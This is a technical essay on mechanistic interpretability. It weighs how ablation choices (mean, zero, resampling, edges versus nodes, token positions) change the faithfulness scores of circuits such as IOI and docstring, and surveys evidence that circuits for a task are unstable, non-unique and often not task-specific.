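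Redwood Research objects to mean ablation for three reasons. It takes the model off its normal distribution in an unprincipled way. It can affect measured performance unpredictably, and it removes variation, which gives an inaccurate picture of how the model works.

### Do Gao and colleagues answer these objections?

Gao and colleagues took inspiration from causal scrubbing but say that their circuits don't fully meet its standard. If a node only needs to distinguish two cases, it should still work when limited to two values. They tested this by putting a step function at every node. This often worked, but the results were noisy and some nodes seemed to need more than two values. For nodes outside the circuit, they report that in early experiments, resampling from the training data was a much harder test to pass than mean ablation.

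They describe using the mean as a "strictly weaker" version of the resampling requirement. This is true if the downstream computation is linear and the loss is convex, but not in general. Under those conditions, the loss at an average is no greater than the average loss. But suppose, for example, that a node is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the output is $|2h - 1|$. Resampling never changes the output from 1, but the mean of 0.5 changes it to 0, so a circuit that leaves out this node would pass with resampling and fail with the mean. Resampling is still usually the harder test in practice. Li and Janson's results at 1,000 edges imply that their best circuits had about three times as much loss with resampling as with the mean.

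Gao and colleagues argue that abnormal activations matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that even then such activations should harm performance much more often than they help. But the test is meant to find out whether the circuit depends on those nodes. Normalisation also makes every circuit depend on them to some extent, because they help determine the size of the residual stream.

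The claim that abnormal activations mostly do harm is plausible for a circuit chosen before the test. It is much less convincing when a search has tried many circuits under the same ablation and kept one that scored well, because the search favours the rare cases in which ablation helps. Drori tested this with a nonsense task that the original model had no reason to learn. The pruned model had to predict "is" after a phrase about someone with a male name, and "when" after a female name. Pruning produced this behaviour with about 30 nodes and a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the target word. The sensible version with "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

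Some nodes in Drori's circuits also changed their function. In one circuit, a node detected questions in the pruned model, but its activation at the end of a sentence in the original model did not predict whether the sentence was a question. Other circuits failed on new inputs that the original model handled well. Drori pruned a model 100 times on sentences where two people had opposite genders and the model had to predict the first person's pronoun, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached the target loss. On sentences where both people had the same gender, many gave almost no probability to the right pronoun, while the original model gave it 81% on average.

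All these circuits used zero ablation, so they don't directly show that the mean is a bad choice. But the explanation may apply to both. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who had seen similar results with another pruning method argues that zero or mean ablation lets a search remove important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. This can happen with any fixed replacement value. Random values make it harder, because the effects would have to cancel on every draw.

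On unpredictable effects, Gao and colleagues reply that mean ablation probably makes the scores noisier and worse on average, but is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. Li and Janson's measurements partly support this, since the mean does much more damage than the best constant. But the normalisation effect consistently makes small circuits look better, so it would not average out over many tasks. Gao and colleagues' rescaling of the logits could hide a circuit's weakness in a similar way. Their reply therefore seems too confident unless someone repeats the tests with the normalisation factors fixed.

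To address the removal of variation, they rely on the experiment in which they ablated the circuit itself and performance collapsed. They claim only that this reduces the problem, and a small example shows why it can't eliminate the problem. Suppose the output is $g \cdot s$, where $s$ is 1 or −1 depending on the right answer, and $g$ is 2 when the model should answer and 0 when it shouldn't. The proposed circuit contains only $s$. Over general text, let $g$ average 1 and $s$ average 0. If we fix $g$ at 1, the output has the right sign on every task input, so the circuit looks sufficient. If we fix $s$ at 0, the output is always 0, so the circuit also looks necessary. But if we resample $g$, half the runs give no answer, which shows that the circuit depends on a node outside it.

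A circuit that fails with resampling isn't necessarily missing anything, though. Li and Janson imagine a classifier with two possible inputs, each with its own label, that relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the best prediction is a probability of one half for each label, which gives a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If we insert the component's activation from the other input, the model gives the correct label a probability of zero and the loss is infinite. A poor score under resampling can exaggerate how much information the circuit lacks. A good score is stronger evidence, because the circuit has to work while the rest of the model feeds it activations from other inputs.

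## Would another test, or another circuit, give a different verdict?

A circuit that scores well can still have three problems. The score may be unstable, so that another reasonable test would give a very different number. The circuit may not be unique, so that other heads or neurons would have scored just as well. Or the explanation of what the circuit does may be wrong. One of these problems doesn't imply another. For example, an unstable score doesn't show that researchers picked the wrong heads, and two circuits with few edges in common may still compute the answer in the same way.

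### Six choices behind one score

The debate goes back to 2024, when Miller and colleagues broke an ablation test down into six choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Units of the graph | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, learned features |
| What we overwrite | Nodes, edges or whole routes |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, the value on another input, noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those the circuit specifies |
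| Direction | Damage a run on the original prompt, or repair a run on a corrupted one |
| Target | The circuit or its complement |

They compared seven published studies, and no two had made all six choices the same way. The measure of performance is a seventh choice.

What counts as a good result depends on whether we ablate or restore activations, and whether we do so in the circuit or its complement. When we run the model on the original prompt, ablating the complement should preserve performance, while ablating the circuit should greatly reduce it. We can also run the model on a corrupted prompt with a different answer and insert activations from the original prompt. Restoring the circuit this way should bring back the original answer, while restoring the complement should not improve performance.

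### The IOI circuit under other tests

Wang and colleagues got their 87% figure by mean-ablating heads, with separate nodes for each token position. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with means over 100 ABC sentences and varied the other choices.

Cutting edges instead of ablating nodes raised the scores substantially. When edges were cut at specific token positions, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. The researchers find this worrying because that version of the test best matches the original claim, which was about connections between heads at particular positions. Replacing the means with activations from single ABC sentences lowered the scores, although the drop was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores.

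Scores were also systematically higher on test sentences where the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", than on those where it came second.

Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging them gives much higher scores. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are 2.25 and 2.5, which gives a score of 111%. The percentages for the two sentences are 75% and 400%, which average 237.5%.

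Scores for individual sentences varied widely. The interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the scores, was as large as 50%, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. They encourage researchers to evaluate the worst case as well as the average.

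All of this shows the score is unstable. Miller and colleagues add that a different test might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit, and so to a different algorithm. That is plausible, but we can't establish it by rescoring a finished circuit.

### Docstrings and sports players

Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak found a circuit in a small four-layer model without MLPs that completes the documentation of Python functions. If a function takes the arguments `file`, `run` and `client`, and the documentation has described the first two, the model should continue with `client`. They specified the circuit's edges and token positions, but they tested only its nodes, at all positions, and ablated with activations from other prompts. They measured the percentage of prompts on which the right argument had the highest logit.

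When Miller and colleagues cut edges instead, the result depended heavily on the replacement values. The docstring circuit did worse than in the original test with resampled activations and better with means. Restricting it to its specified positions gave low scores, although the same restriction had raised the IOI circuit's scores. Miller and colleagues infer that the docstring circuit does significant computation at positions its description leaves out. The new test does count against the explanation, because the explanation specified the positions.

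Another circuit, which Neel Nanda and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B, retrieves the sport a famous athlete plays. After an example about Tiger Woods and golf, the prompt continues "Phil Simms plays the sport of", and the model should answer "football". Accuracy is how often the right sport has the highest logit among football, basketball and baseball. Miller and colleagues found that mean ablation and resampling gave very different results. With resampled activations, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0%.

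Guessing would give an accuracy of 33%, which is roughly what the empty circuit gets under mean ablation. Resampling does worse than guessing because the replacement values come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so the ablated parts of the model push towards a particular wrong answer. Under resampling, even the empty circuit has an accuracy of 0%.

A circuit that scores zero can still move the model part of the way to the right answer. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and −1 for the circuit. The circuit has an accuracy of zero, but its normalised faithfulness is (−1 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.375. Miller and colleagues also point out that Nanda and colleagues wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, rather than the whole circuit, so the result doesn't refute their hypothesis.

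### Do different ablations ask different questions?

One could reply to these results that the tests don't contradict each other. Mean ablation tests whether the circuit can pick the right sport when the rest of the model doesn't strongly favor any sport, while resampling tests whether it can override a preference for another sport. The same circuit can pass the first test and fail the second.

This reply fits the Sports Players result well and agrees with Miller and colleagues' view that the ablation partly determines the task. But it doesn't justify every choice. As they recommend, researchers should test claims about edges by cutting edges, and claims about positions with a test that distinguishes between positions. Other differences, such as averaging over seven reference sentences instead of 100, mostly change how noisy the replacement values are.

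### Extreme scores on single sentences

The variation between sentences may be less serious than it looks. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces the most extreme scores to division by very small numbers. Its faithfulness score is the change in the circuit's preference between two matched prompts, divided by the change in the full model's preference. If the full model's preference hardly changes, a small error becomes a huge percentage. For example, an error of 0.1 is 5% of a change of 2, but 1,000% of a change of 0.01.

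To test whether the extreme scores come from forcing one circuit to fit many sentences, they found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each sentence of one agreement template. With circuits of about 826 edges, most sentences scored well, but one had a faithfulness about 20 away from the ideal of 1. For the same sentence, a circuit of 31 edges was off by 0.267, and some larger ones were off by around 80. Sentences where the full model's preference changed little tended to have a large relative error but a small absolute one. The same trends held for IOI and a third task, and in Pythia-160M.

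Wu and colleagues also explain why a weak preference is harder to capture. When the model's preference is strong, most of the extra strength comes from a few important edges. A larger share of a weak preference comes from many minor edges, and a circuit of fixed size leaves more of them out.

This probably explains scores in the tens of thousands of percent. It explains the wide interquartile range that Miller's team found less convincingly, because a few extreme sentences have little effect on the middle half of the scores.

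### Overwriting the circuit gives steadier results

The choice of replacement value seems to matter less when we ablate a circuit and leave its complement running. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared zero and mean ablation of circuits on six tasks and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under the two ablations correlated at 0.97. For circuits of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the researchers scored the neurons.

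*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) compares eight replacement methods on fixed sets of attention heads in Pythia-410M. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and the model then chooses between two words such as "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The behaviour to explain is how much the logit difference changes with the counts.

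They calculated two scores for each set of heads. The removal score is the share of this change that disappears when they overwrite the heads. The recovery score measures how closely they can reproduce the change by inserting the heads' average outputs from prompts with the opposite counts. Both scores are ideally 1. The table gives the lowest score across the eight methods.

| Order of the symbols | Lowest removal score | Lowest recovery score |
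|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| All Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Li and colleagues had set thresholds of 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery. For every order, at least one replacement method put the removal score below its threshold, so changing the method could turn a pass into a fail. The broader conclusion that these heads matter is much better supported, because in a separate experiment with zero ablation, random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed only 2% to 7% of the change.

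We can't assume that $C(x)$ is equally stable. These experiments overwrite a small part of the model, and the rest still receives mostly normal activations. To compute $C(x)$, we overwrite nearly every node that can be ablated, so the replacement values can affect the result much more.

### Many circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that differ from one another. Their method learns which edges of GPT-2 small to keep and sets the rest to zero. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges.

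For the IOI task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either circuit. That is about twice the 46 or so we would expect if we picked two circuits of these sizes at random from the model's 32,491 edges, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. On the other tasks, the two circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit had an accuracy above 91%.

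They then ran the IOI search twenty times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, when the runs differed only in their random starting points, 20 edges appeared in every circuit.

These results are strong evidence that the circuit isn't unique, which we should expect because different sets of edges can produce the same lead. Suppose the right name needs a lead of at least 4, and the available edges contribute 3, 2, 2 and 1. The edges worth 3 and 1 form one successful circuit, and the two worth 2 form another, with no edges in common. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that contributions add up approximately linearly and that the right answer wins by some margin. With thousands of edges, there are so many combinations that some must give nearly the same output.

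How many circuits pass also depends on how demanding the test is. One experiment searched for IOI circuits under two tests. Any two circuits shared at least 34% of their edges when they had to match the full model's whole probability distribution, but the overlap fell as low as 6.4% when they only had to pick the right name.

The circuit found also depends on the type of ablation. Another search method, ACDC, goes through the edges in turn and removes those that make little difference. Chen and colleagues ran it repeatedly, changing the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. When the replacement values came from another prompt, 174 of the 608 edges found in at least one run appeared in every run. When the replacement values were zeros, the circuits were about six times larger, and only 302 of 6,951 edges appeared in every run.

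Chen and colleagues also claim that the different circuits are all active in the normal model, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. The evidence for this is weaker. When they removed either of the first two IOI circuits, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. If the other circuit were independent, we might expect it to keep working. Perhaps the few edges the circuits share are essential, or some of the remaining edges interfere.

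### Some of the variation is noise

Circuits also differ when nobody tries to make them differ. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same pool of about 10,000 and found a circuit with each. They blame part of the variation on a common method called EAP-IG, which uses Integrated Gradients to score edges. It moves the input from one matched prompt to the other in $K$ steps and scores an activation $a$ as

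$$\frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k,$$

where $g^k$ is the slope of the performance measure with respect to $a$ at step $k$. Every slope gets the same weight, even if the activation hardly moves during that step. They propose weighting each slope by how far the activation actually moves:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k).$$

For example, suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first step, where the slope is 1, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the slope is 10. The measure changes by 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 in total, which is what the new formula gives. The old formula gives 5.5 because it counts the steep second step as half the movement, when it is only a tenth. Circuits found with the new formula overlapped at least as much as those found with the old one, and were about equally faithful. So some of the disagreement between circuits comes from the search method rather than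 the model.

### Different edges, same computation?

Rephrasing the prompts has a larger effect. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement sentences, which came from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. The researchers conclude that the model uses different algorithms for different templates. Since a task can have any number of templates, they argue that a complete circuit for it may be unattainable.

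Low overlap alone is not enough to support this conclusion, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows. In its main task, the model sees a sequence of tokens, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. The researchers kept the task fixed and changed only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran each search three times on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

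The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found with one frequency band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also didn't disrupt the computation. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Someone who compared only the edges would miss this evidence and conclude that the model handles rare tokens differently.

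To check that the analysis could detect a difference, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model had to copy from the prompt, and the other meant it had to answer from memory. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the same analysis detected the difference.

Edge-level testing was important here. Many evaluations keep all of a node's outgoing edges if at least one of them is selected. This inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. A node-based $C(x)$ has a similar weakness because it keeps every connection between the retained nodes.

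*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore supports the claim that circuits aren't unique, but it is evidence against inferring a separate mechanism from each new circuit. It doesn't settle the question about templates, which may differ in ways that token frequencies don't. The natural test is to run the circuit from one template on sentences from another. Wu and colleagues report one suggestive case, in which patching a circuit that had favoured plural verbs in one sentence made the model favour singular verbs in another.

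### Is the circuit specific to its task?

A circuit might be important for addition only because it is important for everything. To investigate this, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* took the top 10% of nodes as the circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task. The circuit for the whole task contained the nodes that appeared in at least half of these circuits. The tasks included addition, Boolean logic, IOI and science questions.

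Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples. For the typical model and task, the shared nodes made up 78% or 89% of each example's circuit, depending on the scoring method. For circuits made of neurons, the share was about 4%.

Specificity showed the reverse pattern. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by just 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit with one scoring method, and by 5.4 points more with the other. For neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points. The two scoring methods also produced different circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task, with an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was less than the overlap of 0.56 between one method's circuits for two different tasks.

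An "addition circuit" that is equally necessary for science questions may well be essential for addition, but it isn't specific to addition, so its name is misleading. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs.

The low consistency of neurons is harder to interpret. Different sums may require different neurons even if the model uses one general method, and examples from a single narrow template might share many more neurons. Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits come from narrow templates, so these results aren't direct evidence against those circuits.

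### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Removing 10% of a model's components can damage it even if they have nothing to do with the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* therefore compares each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads, MLP blocks or neurons:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of full model}}.$$

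If a perfect model falls to 80% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.6. The component circuits for Boolean logic had low necessity despite being consistent, so nodes can recur across examples without mattering much for the task.

Claudia Shi and colleagues had developed formal versions of such comparisons in 2024, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They test three properties of an ideal circuit:

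- **Preserved behaviour:** the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better on a given input.
- **Localisation:** once we remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing an edge should do more damage than removing an edge that is known to be unnecessary. To get such edges, they add random paths to the circuit.

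They also used less strict tests of whether a circuit preserves more of the behaviour than random circuits do, and whether removing it does more harm than removing a random circuit. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The two built into compiled models matched the ideal properties, while the four from trained transformers, including the IOI and docstring circuits, matched them to varying degrees.

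A circuit can pass the first test without matching the model on individual inputs. In the earlier example, the model had a logit difference of 3 on two sentences, while the circuit had 6 on one and 0 on the other. If this pattern continued, the circuit would do better than the model on half the inputs and pass. A circuit that fails a strict test can be incomplete and still contain much of the mechanism.

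### Three edges that solve the task in the wrong way

Chen and colleagues' twenty IOI circuits share 11 edges. When run alone, these edges still gave the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues searched within them and found a three-edge circuit with 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the embedding to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the logits.

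The head is one of Wang and colleagues' two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. In the full model, it works against the right answer, but its wiring here suggests how it could produce that answer. All the edges into the head's query and key are set to zero, so every position has the same key and the head attends to all positions equally. It therefore copies from "John" twice and from "Mary" once, and lowers the logit of "John" more.

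If this is correct, the circuit solves the task by counting names, without any of the heads that normally detect the repetition and redirect attention. Its accuracy is high, but it would poorly explain how GPT-2 small does the task. The result also depends on zero ablation, which removes the head's normal attention pattern, and on a measure that ignores the size of the difference between the two names.

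Chen and colleagues use the three edges to argue that no core is indispensable. When they banned all three, their search could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. The search succeeded when they split the sentences by the order of the names. But this split makes the task easier, because the answer is always in the same place within each group. A circuit could choose the first name in one group and the second in the other without checking which name occurs twice.
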